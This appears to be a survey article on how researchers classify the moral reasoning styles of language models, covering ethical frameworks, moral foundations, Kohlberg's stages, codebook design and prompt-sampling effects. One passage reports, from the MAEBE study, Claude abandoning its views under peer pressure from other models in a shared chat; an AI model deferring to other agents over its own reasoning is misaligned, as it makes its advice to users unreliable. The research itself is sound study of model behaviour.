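# Classifying the moral reasoning styles of language models

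## Verdicts, ethical theories and styles of moral reasoning

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are conversational interfaces to such models. People ask chatbots moral questions, such as how to treat a dying relative or whether to report a colleague, and a typical answer includes a judgment and reasons for it. Researchers who classify moral reasoning styles sort these answers by their style of argument. The researchers borrow terms from moral philosophy, which develops theories of right and wrong, and from moral psychology, which studies how people make and justify moral judgments.

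Most research on the morals of language models has focused on the judgments they reach. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the models' moral competence. All but one test judgments, while 33 (48%) also ask for a justification. Papers that examine the justification often use the word "reasoning" for several different things without distinguishing them.

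### Four things in one answer

A verdict is the answer to a moral question without the reasons for it, such as "permissible" or "the first option". A value is something the answer treats as worth protecting, such as fairness, honesty or life. An ethical framework is a theory of what makes acts right or wrong, and an answer uses one when its argument depends on that theory, whether or not the theory is named. A moral reasoning style is the recurring way an answer frames the question and supports the verdict, including which reasons, vocabulary and authorities it uses. A rationale is a single distinct reason, such as "more people survive".

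These four can vary separately. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, put five classic dilemmas to eight models. In one, a man named Heinz steals a drug he cannot afford to save his wife. When pressed, all eight models judged the theft justified, but their reasons differed. GPT-5's rationale was that life outweighs property. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer treated the case as an emergency exception that gives no general permission to steal, and Grok 4's was based on institutional failure and urgent need. The dilemma's wording partly explains the shared verdict, since the druggist charges an extreme markup and Heinz has run out of lawful options, but it left room for different arguments.

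Values can also differ when verdicts agree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas and reports that the models matched human judgments where people largely agreed, but relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Conversely, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that verdicts diverged across languages while the frameworks behind them stayed much the same. Utilitarian reasoning dominated, and care ethics was a steady second theme.

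A single answer can also use more than one ethical framework. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, describe two models that both conclude a doctor may break confidentiality to prevent harm. One weighs consequences throughout, while the other begins with a duty, moves to the doctor's character and ends with costs and benefits. When they had models reason in four steps, the dominant framework changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of the transitions between steps, and fewer than a fifth of the answers kept one framework throughout. Their third step asked for "multiple perspectives", which may have encouraged some of the switching. Even so, a single framework label for a whole answer usually simplifies its reasoning.

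### One verdict in three styles

Suppose a woman has applied for a permit to open a small shop. An official tells her the review may take another two months and privately suggests that an unofficial fee would shorten it. A complaints office exists and usually settles cases within three weeks. May she pay the fee?

The case and the three answers below are invented. The case is based on a vignette in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026). Two of the styles take their names from that paper's scale, which runs from liberal philosophical to institutionally diagnostic reasoning.

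A liberal philosophical answer:

> No. Every applicant has an equal right to a fair hearing, and she would be buying an advantage over people who cannot afford one. She is free to pursue her livelihood, but not by wronging others who are doing the same.

An answer that cites rules and procedure:

> No. The fee is not in the published schedule, and the anti-bribery statute forbids payments not listed there. She should ask for written notice of what is missing from her application, keep a record of the conversation and file a complaint.

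An institutionally diagnostic answer:

> No, because the complaints office settles cases in about three weeks. She can get her permit without paying, and a payment would teach officials that delaying permits earns them money. If complaints went unanswered and every shopkeeper had to pay, the rule would protect nobody and the answer could be yes.

The first answer uses the words "equal right", "fair", "free" and "wronging", which express general principles, and it would read the same for a permit office in any country. The second appeals to documents, citing a "published schedule", a "statute" and "written notice". In the third, the phrase "because the complaints office works" and the sentence beginning "If complaints went unanswered" make the verdict depend on how the institution performs.

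Counting institutional vocabulary would not separate the procedural answer from the diagnostic one. The procedural answer uses many institutional terms but does not address whether complaints have any effect. A better test is to change a fact. If the complaints office never replied to anyone, the liberal philosophical and procedural answers could stay exactly the same, but the diagnostic answer would lose its main support. A coder (the person or model assigning the labels) with only one answer to read cannot run this test, but can still ask which fact the verdict depends on.

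| Answer | Verdict | Values | Nearest ethical framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal philosophical | No | Equality, fairness, autonomy | Deontology or contractualism |
| Rules and procedure | No | Legality, orderly process | None clearly |
| Institutionally diagnostic | No | Honest administration, livelihood | Consequentialism, perhaps contractarianism |

The choice of question limits which styles can appear. Powdthavee contrasts bribery and tax evasion, where the right answer depends on whether institutions work as intended, with deceiving a friend, where it does not. The question about the friend therefore leaves little room for a style of reasoning that diagnoses institutional problems.

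A style label also doesn't show how good the reasoning is. In *Discerning What Matters*, Snoswell, Lazar and colleagues (2025) grade moral reasoning on five abilities: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighting them, attaching moral reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgment and noticing missing information. An answer in any of the three styles could do well or badly on all five.

### The ethical frameworks

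Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes. The best-known version is utilitarianism. In Jeremy Bentham's form, the right act produces the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone affected, counting each person's welfare equally. Deontologists hold that duties, rules or rights limit what we may do, whatever the outcome. Immanuel Kant held that we should act only on principles we could will as universal laws, and never treat people merely as means. Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what a good and practically wise person would do.

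van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, illustrate the contrast with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A consequentialist diverts it, because four fewer people die that way. For a deontologist the difficulty is that diverting it means killing someone innocent on purpose, which the larger number saved may not excuse. A virtue ethicist looks at whoever is standing at the switch: would someone brave, kind and sensible divert the trolley, and what would doing so reveal about their character?

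Care ethicists begin with relationships and the needs of particular people who depend on one another. In the permit case, they would ask who relies on the shop's income and what its owner owes those people.

Contractualism and contractarianism are easy to confuse. Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, call an act wrong when it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and they compare individuals' strongest complaints instead of adding up benefits. Contractarians, following David Gauthier, ground morality in the rules that self-interested people would agree to in a bargain because each does better under them than without cooperation. In the permit case, a contractualist would consider the applicant who waits longer because she cannot afford the fee, while a contractarian would ask whether people who obey the rule still gain from it. The contractarian question comes closest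 to institutional diagnosis, since an office that only extracts money gives applicants little in return for their compliance.

A coder who equates statutes with Kantian duties because both involve rules will find far more deontology than is there. "The fee schedule does not include it" cites a rule but contains no theory of right and wrong. Style and ethical framework can also vary separately. "Bribery harms more people than it helps" is a general consequentialist argument, while the diagnostic answer's point about teaching officials that delay is profitable is a consequentialist argument about a specific office.

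### Moral foundations and Kohlberg's stages

Two vocabularies from psychology appear in this research almost as often as the philosophical ones. Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004, names recurrent domains of moral concern. In the version that Neuman and colleagues used there are five:

- Care: whether anyone suffers, and whether others treat them kindly and shield them from harm.
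- Fairness: whether people get what they are due, including their rights and a proper return for what they give.
- Loyalty: standing by one's own group, such as a family, a team or a nation.
- Authority: respect for rank, rightful leaders and inherited custom, and doing one's duty within them.
- Purity: keeping away from what seems contaminating or degrading, and honouring what seems sacred.

Psychologists commonly describe Care and Fairness as "individualizing" foundations, while the other three bind people to groups and traditions. Snoswell and colleagues found that moral foundations theory was the most common framework in their survey, though only nine of the 69 papers used it.

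The theory is useful for classifying subject matter. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses it this way, combining types of moral concern with social settings so that its test cases cover a wide range of both. A foundation label can show, for example, that the permit answer is about fairness, but not whether the argument from fairness relies on rights, outcomes or the state of the permit office.

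Lawrence Kohlberg ordered kinds of moral justification into six stages, which he meant to describe how people's moral reasoning matures. The stage depends on the reason a person gives rather than the verdict. The sentences on the right are invented examples for the permit case.

| Level | Stage | A reason at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1. Obedience and punishment | "She could go to prison for it." |
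| Preconventional | 2. Instrumental exchange and self-interest | "The fee costs less than two months without income." |
| Conventional | 3. Interpersonal conformity | "Her neighbours would think less of her." |
| Conventional | 4. Law, duty and social order | "The law forbids it, and order depends on people keeping the law." |
| Postconventional | 5. Social contract and rights | "We have common rules so that everyone gets the same hearing." |
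| Postconventional | 6. Universal ethical principles | "Nobody should act on a principle that she could not want everyone to follow." |

The stages do not fit language models well. Neuman and colleagues point out that models have no childhood and do not pass through stages, so when the eight models placed most of their own reasoning at Stages 5 and 6, this was evidence of how they describe themselves, not of how they developed. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral explanations of 13 models and found the same concentration at Stages 5 and 6. With nearly every answer at the top of the scale, the stages also do little to distinguish one answer from another.

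Neuman and colleagues warn against treating categories from the three vocabularies as equivalents, such as Authority, Stage 4 and deontology, because the vocabularies "operate at different levels": form of argument, domain of concern and structure of justification. Their example is the footbridge version of the trolley problem, where the only way to save five people is to push someone off a bridge. A refusal to push may be based on a rule against intentional killing, a Care concern and universal rights all at once, and a coder could correctly record all three. The vocabularies also group ideas differently. The Fairness foundation includes both reciprocity and rights, but Kohlberg puts simple exchange at Stage 2 and rights at Stage 5.

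The two psychological schemes also come from rival accounts of moral judgment. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, Kohlberg belongs to a rationalist tradition in which moral judgment results from deliberate reasoning, whereas Haidt is an intuitionist who holds that emotion typically drives it. We therefore have no reason to expect categories from one account to translate into the other. None of the three vocabularies has a category for whether institutions function, so a researcher interested in that needs separate style labels.

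### What "liberal" and "diagnostic" mean here

"Liberal" in "liberal philosophical" refers to a tradition of argument from rights, autonomy, fairness and harm, not to a party or the left. A conservative who condemns the permit fee because every citizen deserves equal treatment is arguing in this style.

Moral Foundations Theory makes the confusion easier, because Haidt associates liberals with a stronger emphasis on Care and Fairness, and conservatives with a more even weighting of all five foundations. When Neuman and colleagues asked eight models to rank the foundations, seven put Care first and Fairness second, and Gemini reversed the two. This resembles the liberal profile, but the models' justifications were mostly universalistic: harm and reciprocity apply to everyone, while loyalty and purity depend more on particular groups. Neuman and colleagues therefore don't interpret the ranking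 as party advocacy. That seems right, though they cannot tell whether the ranking comes from the training text, later safety training or the wording of the question.

"Diagnostic" reasoning examines whether an institution works, roughly as a mechanic diagnoses an engine. For example, it considers whether a permit office processes applications and whether complaints have any effect. The term does not refer to medicine or to the mental condition of a user or a model, so an answer about a hospital is diagnostic only if its verdict depends on whether the hospital's procedures work.

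### Who uses such labels

Auditors need classifications of reasoning style for systems that give moral advice or act on people's behalf. Snoswell and colleagues mention chatbots that advise on end-of-life decisions and assistants that help with ethical problems at work. In a *Nature* paper described by UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that public trust depends on "showing how and why a model responds to a moral scenario". Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) likewise want to distinguish coherent moral reasoning from surface-level compliance in *MoReBench*. An auditor who finds only liberal philosophical answers to the permit question has learned that the chatbot would probably give the same advice whether the complaints office works or its staff take bribes. Whether that is a fault is a further moral question, which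 a list of verdicts from well-run offices would not have raised.

Developers can use the labels to see what a change to a model has done. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* introduces a prompting technique that encourages a model to consider a wider range of values, and checking whether it succeeds requires labelling the values before and after. The same is true of attempts to steer a model toward a different moral profile, which 13 of the 69 papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues evaluate.

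Researchers who compare models perhaps have the clearest need to classify reasoning as well as verdicts. The eight models that Neuman and colleagues studied mostly reached the same judgments, but they differed in their rationales, their readiness to decide at all, and the weight they gave to rules, outcomes and roles. Comparing only their verdicts on the Heinz dilemma would have shown no difference among them.

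## Building the categories

To classify a model's answers, a coder needs a list of categories, and the list limits what a study can find. If the list has no category for reasoning about whether institutions work, coders will put that reasoning in another category. Researchers build these lists in three ways, which they often combine. Some take categories from ethical theory or moral psychology, some read a sample of answers and note the reasons in them, and some use a clustering algorithm to group similar items and then name the groups.

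### Starting from theory

To study how moral frameworks change between reasoning steps, Huang, Kwak and An took their categories from ethical theory. They wanted frameworks that cover the main traditions of normative ethics, that evaluate actions in different ways, and that earlier researchers had already tried on language models. Their five frameworks include Kantian deontology, utilitarianism and Aristotelian virtue ethics.

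Theory gives coders definitions that philosophers have long debated, and readers can at least compare the results of two studies that both count deontological answers. It also supplies categories that may be absent from the sample. A researcher can learn that none of a thousand answers use care ethics only if care ethics was one of the categories.

A list of categories can be so short that it determines the result. *Where Paths Split* (2026) has a model judge a narrator's behaviour and give a one-sentence reason, which must begin by naming either deontology or utilitarianism as its perspective. The output therefore can't show how often the model reasons about character or care. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) offers six options: the same two, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualism and "other". Utilitarian and deontological labels still made up at least 75%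 of responses across five model families. However, the models chose these labels themselves, and a model may pick the best-known name for an argument that a philosopher would classify differently.

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), an early project on chatbots, took its categories from moral psychology. It contains 38,000 pairs of a question and a chatbot's reply. For each pair, annotators wrote "rules of thumb" such as "Breaking the law is wrong", producing 99,000 distinct rules. They then recorded whether the reply agreed with the rule, disagreed or did neither, and assigned the rule to any number of six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty), or to none. Writing the rule first kept the annotator's reading of the reply separate from the theory. But the corpus includes only questions and replies containing a word from a moral foundations dictionary,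 so nobody can use it to estimate how much moral talk falls outside the foundations.

### Starting from the answers

Reading models' answers turns up reasons that a theorist would be unlikely to list. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) read about 100 answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars and drew up 16 rationales, including saving whoever has more dependents and saving whoever might inspire others. But such a list is fitted to the questions it came from. Theirs includes favouring humans over animals and saving the physically strong, but a coder working on the permit case would use little besides "Appeal to Law" and "Egalitarianism".

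A clustering algorithm can handle far more text than a human reader, and it doesn't need a list of categories at the start. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Values in the Wild*, a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A small Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale from purely objective ("What's the capital of France?") to purely subjective ("Should I become a vegetarian?"). The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations in the two most subjective levels. This filter selects conversations that call for judgment, whether or not they involve ethics. Advice on scaling a database, for example, counts as mostly subjective.

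Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and listed the values in the assistant's messages. Its instructions were to look for values that the assistant endorsed while helping, promoted through its own choices and framing, introduced on its own, or implied by redirecting a request. The model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and then, without a preset list, named each value in one to four words or answered "none".

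In one public conversation, a user demanded proof that foreign-exchange trading is forbidden in Islam, and the assistant declined to rule on it and pointed to qualified scholars. The extracted values were epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. In another, a user wanted shorter titles for products such as artificial desserts, and the extracted values were helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A variant of the extraction prompt that counted only explicitly stated values returned "none" for this second conversation, so whether the assistant expressed any values there depends on the definition.

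The extraction produced 3,307 distinct values, with about four mentions per conversation. To protect privacy, the researchers had removed anything that occurred in only one or a few conversations, so the rarest values are missing.

The grouping worked upwards in rounds:

1. An embedding model turned each value into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings received similar numbers.
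2. K-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups around central points, sorted the values into neighbourhoods.
3. A language model proposed broader categories for each neighbourhood, taking into account values just outside its border, and merged duplicates.
4. The procedure assigned every value to a broader category and then renamed each category to fit its final contents.

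In the next round, the researchers applied the same steps to the new categories. They chose the number of levels, L, and the number of top categories, n_top, in advance, and aimed for each level to have r times as many groups as the level below, where r = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1)). With 3,307 values at the bottom (n_base), 5 categories at the top and 4 levels, r is about 0.115, which gives roughly 380 and 44 groups for the two middle levels. The published taxonomy has 266 and 26, presumably because the model merged duplicates.

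The five top categories are practical values (31.4% of all mentions), epistemic (22.2%), social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal (11.1%). The researchers reviewed every cluster and rewrote unclear or inaccurate names, so the number five was their decision rather than a finding about Claude, and the names are partly theirs.

The method found values that a borrowed list would have missed. Epistemic values were the second-largest group, yet few established lists of human values include anything like logical coherence. Autonomy also appeared in separate forms for patients, learners and teams. But the output is poorly suited to classifying moral reasoning. Like a moral foundation, "patient autonomy" names a concern and not the argument for it. The two most common values, helpfulness and professionalism, describe good service more than ethics.

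Human reviewers accepted the extracted values in 98.8% of 80 conversations. They saw the model's list and judged whether it covered what they would have named, which is an easier test than producing the same list independently. Huang, Durmus and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure agreement between reviewers. The 98.8% applies only to the extraction, not to the five groups.

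### A list built for one experiment

Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, studied how language models discuss moral statements in groups. Each model rated its agreement with a statement on a scale of 1 to 7 and gave a one-sentence rationale. An LLM judge then assigned each response one to three labels from a list of 26, which the researchers had developed with the help of other AI models. Ten labels cover moral reasoning, eight cover interaction within the group, and eight cover the quality or form of the argument. Most come with phrases for the judge to look for.

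| Category | What the judge looks for | Indicator phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The best overall outcome | "overall benefit" |
| Deontological | Duties, rights and rules, whatever the outcome | "moral duty", "inherently wrong" |
| Authority-based | Appeals to experts, authorities or institutions | "according to experts", "institutional guidelines" |
| In-group loyalty | Loyalty to a group placed above other concerns | "team solidarity", "community bonds" |
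| Harm avoidance | Preventing harm | "do no harm", "protect vulnerable" |
| Legalistic | Laws, policies and regulations | "according to policy", "institutional guidelines" |
| Peer pressure | Giving up a view because others disagree | "based on the majority view" |

The other moral categories are virtue, care, fairness, liberty and purity, so the list combines philosophical theories with moral foundations. Tailoring the list to the experiment helped because it added peer pressure, a category ethical theory lacks. When models talked in a shared chat, the judge found peer pressure in about 62.8% of the relevant responses from Claude and 0.2% of those from Gemini.

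The categories overlap, however. "Institutional guidelines" is an indicator for both authority-based and legalistic reasoning, so a judge that finds the phrase must choose between them or use two of its three labels. A category's name can also suggest more than its definition supports. "Self-interest" covers reasoning in which a model trusts its own analysis over the group's, with indicators such as "from my perspective". When *MAEBE* describes models answering alone as using "more self-interested reasoning", a reader could easily take this to mean selfishness. Erisken and colleagues list several checks on the judge but give no figures for its agreement with people.

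In the permit case, two categories on the list fit the answer that cites the fee schedule, but none fits the answer that depends on the complaints office. A judge would probably call the second answer utilitarian because it mentions consequences.

### One label, several labels or shares

Giving each answer a single label makes counting simple but hides the mixtures that Huang, Kwak and An found. Using several labels preserves the mixtures, but the percentages then add up to more than 100, and a passing remark counts as much as the main argument. In *One Model, Many Morals*, the judge marks which of 15 reasoning stages are present, such as stakeholder analysis and consequence weighing, and separately assesses how much influence each of 10 ethical frameworks has.

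The coder can also divide 100 points among the categories, giving 80 to consequences and 20 to fairness, for example, if an argument relies mostly on consequences and a little on fairness. The total is fixed, so a higher share for one theory means a lower share for another. Scores can instead be independent. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) splits three theories into criteria and scores each from 0 to 100. GPT-5 averaged 92.56 for deontology, 85.00 for utilitarianism and 89.13 for virtue, while people averaged 76.88, 73.75 and 72.69. Converted to shares, GPT-5's scores become 35, 32 and 33, and the human scores become 34, 33 and 33, so the large difference in level disappears. Independent scores measure how well a response satisfies each theory, but classifying styles requires shares, or something like them, because they measure which theory the response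 relies on most.

### Ordered or unordered

The five categories on Powdthavee's liberal-to-diagnostic scale are ordered, unlike most lists of ethical frameworks. Virtue ethics, for example, does not lie between deontology and utilitarianism. An order lets a researcher treat a disagreement between neighbouring categories as smaller than one between the two ends, but it only makes sense if the answers differ mainly along that one dimension. An answer that the applicant may pay because her children depend on the shop's income, for instance, is based on neither general principles nor the performance of the permit office, so putting it in the middle of the scale would misdescribe it.

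### Sentence, rationale or whole answer

Coding by sentence is easy to apply consistently because sentence boundaries are easy to find. But it gives longer answers more labels, so a model that makes the same point about fairness in four sentences gets four fairness labels. Some reasons also span more than one sentence. In the diagnostic permit answer, the remark that payment teaches officials to delay would look like ordinary consequentialism without the sentence about unanswered complaints.

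Samway and colleagues use the rationale as their unit, which removes the repetition but makes the coder decide where one reason ends and the next begins. Coding the whole answer suits style best, since style concerns the whole argument. A workable compromise is to list the rationales first and then label the whole answer by the one the verdict depends on, which gives a second coder a list to check.

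### Refusals, hedges and mixed answers

Studies handle refusals differently, which makes them hard to compare. Samway and colleagues repeat the question up to ten times until the model gives a reason and a decision in the required format, so refusals rarely reach their data. Erisken and colleagues exclude invalid responses, which affects some models more than others. Google's model gave empty or irrelevant responses 24.9% of the time, and Meta's Llama gave off-topic responses 23.9% of the time, so a style profile of either model describes only the remaining responses.

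Anthropic's classification of how Claude responds to a user's values uses "strong resistance" whenever Claude refuses or declines to answer at any point. This groups a polite unwillingness to give an opinion with active opposition. The judge did not always follow the rule. In the conversation about foreign-exchange trading, the assistant twice declined to take a position, but the judge chose "neutral acknowledgment".

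That conversation also shows why a refusal needs two codes, one for the verdict and one for the reasons. The assistant gave no verdict, but it did give reasons, including the variety of scholarly opinion, and a coder who discards the answer loses them. Discarding a hedged answer can also lose a full argument on each side. Erisken and colleagues have a category for balancing several perspectives, and separate ones for rationales that are vague, circular, irrelevant or missing. These distinctions are useful because an answer that weighs two good reasons and an answer that gives none can both end with "it depends".

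### Reasons that fit two theories

Samway and colleagues sorted their 16 rationales under consequentialism and deontology, with an "Other" label for anything that fits neither. "Max Hope", under consequentialism, is the rationale of saving the weaker person because that gives everyone involved a better chance of surviving. A related rationale, "Save the Vulnerable", is under deontology. It prioritises whoever is more vulnerable, without a reason based on outcomes or anything else, and a deontologist could support it with a duty to protect people who cannot protect themselves.

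A consequentialist could support it as well. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian could, for example, value each person's welfare at its square root. Raising someone from 1 to 4 units then adds 1 to the total (√4 − √1), while giving the same three units to someone with 9 adds only about 0.46 (√12 − √9). The prioritarian helps the worse-off person and still chooses the act with the best outcome. A care ethicist could give the same advice for another reason, and the categories for *MAEBE*'s judge list "protect vulnerable" under harm avoidance.

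The consequentialist list also has a questionable entry, "Max Past Contribution", which favours the person who has done more for society. Saving someone produces no further benefit from what they did in the past, and many people would say the reason for saving them is that they deserve it. "Retributive Justice", which favours the innocent over wrongdoers and is also based on past conduct, is on the deontological list. A consequentialist can defend rewarding past service because it encourages others, but the coder would need to see that argument in the answer.

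The number of answers counted as deontological depends partly on how researchers classify ambiguous rationales. They can show how much by reporting each rationale separately and recalculating the totals with the ambiguous ones moved to other categories. Coders can also label the theory only when the answer includes an explanation of why the reason matters, and otherwise write "not stated".

### A specimen codebook

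The codebook below classifies the style of answers to the permit question and similar cases, with a separate column for ethical frameworks. The categories are unranked, which allows the codebook to include answers about relationships.

| Category | Definition | Include when | Exclude when | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal philosophical | The verdict rests on a general principle such as rights, autonomy, fairness or harm. | The principle would support the same verdict in any permit office. | The principle decides the case only together with a fact about how well this office works. | "Bribery harms more people than it helps." Include: it mentions consequences, but not those of a particular office. |
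| Rules and procedure | The verdict rests on what a law, policy or official process requires. | The answer treats the rule as sufficient reason. | The answer bases the rule's force on fairness or on whether the office enforces it. | "File a complaint, since that is what the office is for." Include: it names a purpose but does not claim that complaints succeed. |
| Institutionally diagnostic | The verdict depends on whether an institution does its job. | Changing a fact about the institution's performance would change or seriously weaken the verdict. | The answer describes the institution, but the verdict would stand either way. | "Officials there are corrupt, but paying violates other applicants' rights." Exclude: code as liberal philosophical. |
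| Relationships and care | The verdict rests on the needs of particular people and their ties to the applicant. | The answer says who depends on whom and gives this weight in the decision. | Sympathy appears only in the tone. | "She should think of vulnerable applicants." Exclude: it names no relationship. Code as liberal philosophical if it appeals to harm or fairness. |
| No codable reason | The answer gives no reason, or only repeats its verdict. | The model refuses without explanation, or calls the payment wrong because it is unethical. | A refusal or a hedged answer contains a reason. | "I can't advise on this, but everyone deserves equal treatment." Exclude: code as liberal philosophical, with no verdict. |

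The coder lists the reasons in an answer, records the verdict, and labels the whole answer according to the reason without which the verdict would be unsupported. This rule fails when two reasons are each sufficient. Consider the answer "She shouldn't pay, because the fee is not in the schedule and complaints succeed within three weeks." If complaints stopped succeeding, the schedule would still rule out the payment, and if the schedule changed, she could still avoid paying by complaining. The coder should record both labels without ranking them, even though the schedule comes first.

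## Choosing prompts and sampling answers

How a researcher collects a model's answers affects which reasoning styles turn up. The same model may argue from duty in one answer and from outcomes in the next because the case or the wording changed, or by chance.

### Dilemmas, advice requests and workplace tasks

A prompt can raise a moral issue through a classic dilemma, such as the trolley problem, a request for advice ("My colleague is padding his expenses. Should I report him?"), or a workplace task, such as drafting a permit office's reply to a complaint. Classic dilemmas make answers easy to compare because they fix the facts and leave few options, but they also make some reasons easier to use than others. The trolley problem, for example, states how many people will die but includes no institution whose performance could matter. An advice request lets the model ask for missing facts or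 suggest a third option. A workplace task can show what the model treats as relevant when nobody has asked a moral question.

For *Conscience conflict?* (2025), Hota and Jokinen wrote six long vignettes with three options each and gave them to five open models, which anyone can download: Mistral, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. Each model answered each vignette ten times, choosing an option and justifying it, for 300 answers in all. One annotator trained in normative ethics then gave each justification one of seven codes: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, care, justice, pragmatism or unresolved conflict.

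No model kept to one framework. When an engineer could save a collapsing bridge by cutting power to a hospital, all five models gave utilitarian reasons. The answers relied mostly on virtue ethics when a manager had to decide whether to expose a kind older colleague's hidden mistake, especially those from Mistral and Phi-4. When a guard's sick niece needed to enter a quarantined community, the answers mixed reasons of duty and care.

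Hota and Jokinen interpret these shifts as a lack of ethical coherence. But the answer options also supplied different reasons in each vignette. One option in the bridge case reads "likely saving 50+ lives but risking 3–5 in the hospital", which is most of a utilitarian argument, and one in the promotion case includes "fairness matters". Hota and Jokinen acknowledge that value-laden options are a problem. Since each vignette had only one version, the effects of subject and wording cannot be separated. A thoughtful person might also reason differently about a bridge and a promotion, so six cases on six subjects are weak evidence of a model's usual style.

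### Forced choices and negated questions

Forced choices are easy to count, but they can misrepresent what a model thinks about a case. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas from seven fields, including medicine, finance and the military. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model read one of four proposals and had to answer "agree" or "disagree":

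- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

They collected 30 answers for every combination of model, dilemma and wording, 26,880 in all, and converted each answer into a stance on the act. Agreeing that he should rob the store counts as endorsing robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest endorsement rate across the wordings minus the lowest. A model whose endorsement rate ranges from 20% to 70% across the wordings scores 0.5.

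| Proposal | Chinese models | US commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| Should not do it | 21% | 34% | 77% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 39% | 32% | 31% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 44% | 57% | 100% |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison, because the other two proposals add a goal and a condition. The wording also affected how similar the models looked. Pairs of models agreed 73% of the time about what someone should do, but only 59% of the time about what someone should not do.

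The small models disagreed with about three-quarters of the proposals in either wording, and the scoring counted "disagree" as endorsement whenever the proposal contained "not", so the 77% does not show widespread approval of robbery and similar acts. Two trained annotators read 198 of the answers to find out what they meant. Besides marking an answer as endorsing or opposing the act, they could label its stance as uncertain, as a refusal, or as "permissible but not required". Of the 102 answers that the scoring counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) were not, and 25 of those 39 opposed the act. In 13% of the whole sample, the model's reasons contradicted its own "agree" or "disagree".

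In the human coding, support for the act was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". Elkins and Chun conclude that the instability is real but that the most extreme figures largely reflect mislabelled opposition and refusals. An open answer is therefore safer for classifying styles. A researcher who needs a forced choice should add "permissible but not required" and "it depends", and have coders read the reasons as well. It also matters whether the model gives its decision or its reasons first. Elkins and Chun required the decision first, so the reasons justify a choice the model had already made. A version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.20 on their index, compared with 0.47 for the version that doesn't.

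### Ten ethical framings

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, used one to tell 14 models that they were ethics experts guided by a particular outlook. Nine versions of the prompt each named a different outlook, such as utilitarianism, deontology, family loyalty or obedience to law, and a tenth named none. The models answered 27 trolley problems, some of them absurd, with "Yes" to pull the lever or "No" to leave it, and explained each choice. This produced 3,780 answers, one for each combination of model, prompt version and problem.

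The average rate of "Yes" was 82% under utilitarianism, 80% under virtue ethics, 66% with no outlook named, 63% under deontology, 37% under obedience to law and 31% under family loyalty. These rates describe only the verdicts, which the explanations sometimes contradicted. Ding and colleagues found such contradictions in 5% of answers under utilitarianism, 8% with no outlook named and 14% under deontology. They attribute the last figure to a clash between a rule against harming innocents and consequentialist decisions when the stakes were high. A coder who read only the explanations could record deontology for a verdict reached on consequentialist grounds.

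The framings differed in length and detail as well as theory, which may explain some of the differences in the answers. The utilitarian framing was a single-sentence slogan, while the virtue framing listed several rules. The version with no outlook is not a neutral baseline, since it casts the model as an ethics expert and tells it to answer "without evasion". Each combination was answered only once, so it is unknown how many answers would have changed on a second attempt.

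### The same questions in several languages

The first version of *One Model, Many Morals* tested the effect of language by translating two English datasets of moral scenarios into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. Seven open models judged the scenarios in each language, reasoning step by step. The LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, then scored each explanation for the ten ethical frameworks. Explanations in Hindi and Urdu leaned towards deontology and divine command theory, which grounds duties in God's commands. Explanations in English and Spanish leaned towards utilitarianism and social contract theory.

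The contrary finding, that frameworks stay much the same across languages, comes from a later, larger version of the same study. It used 13 models, replaced German and Urdu with Arabic and Russian, and added scenarios that people had written and judged in their own languages. Its framework scores come from the explanations of a single model, Qwen 3.5 27B. It is hard to say which of these changes altered the conclusion, but neither result should be treated as a general fact about language models.

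The model's answers to one case in the later version differed between languages. In this case, someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because she overworked herself and is taking a break. The model accepted this as a reasonable explanation in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. It rejected the explanation in Arabic, and its stated reason was that the trainer could no longer train anyone effectively. The Arabic answer differs from the others in its interpretation of the trainer's break as well as in its verdict.

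Missing answers complicate the comparison. In the first version, refusals and formatting errors were far more common in languages such as Hindi and Urdu, and the accuracy scores exclude those answers.

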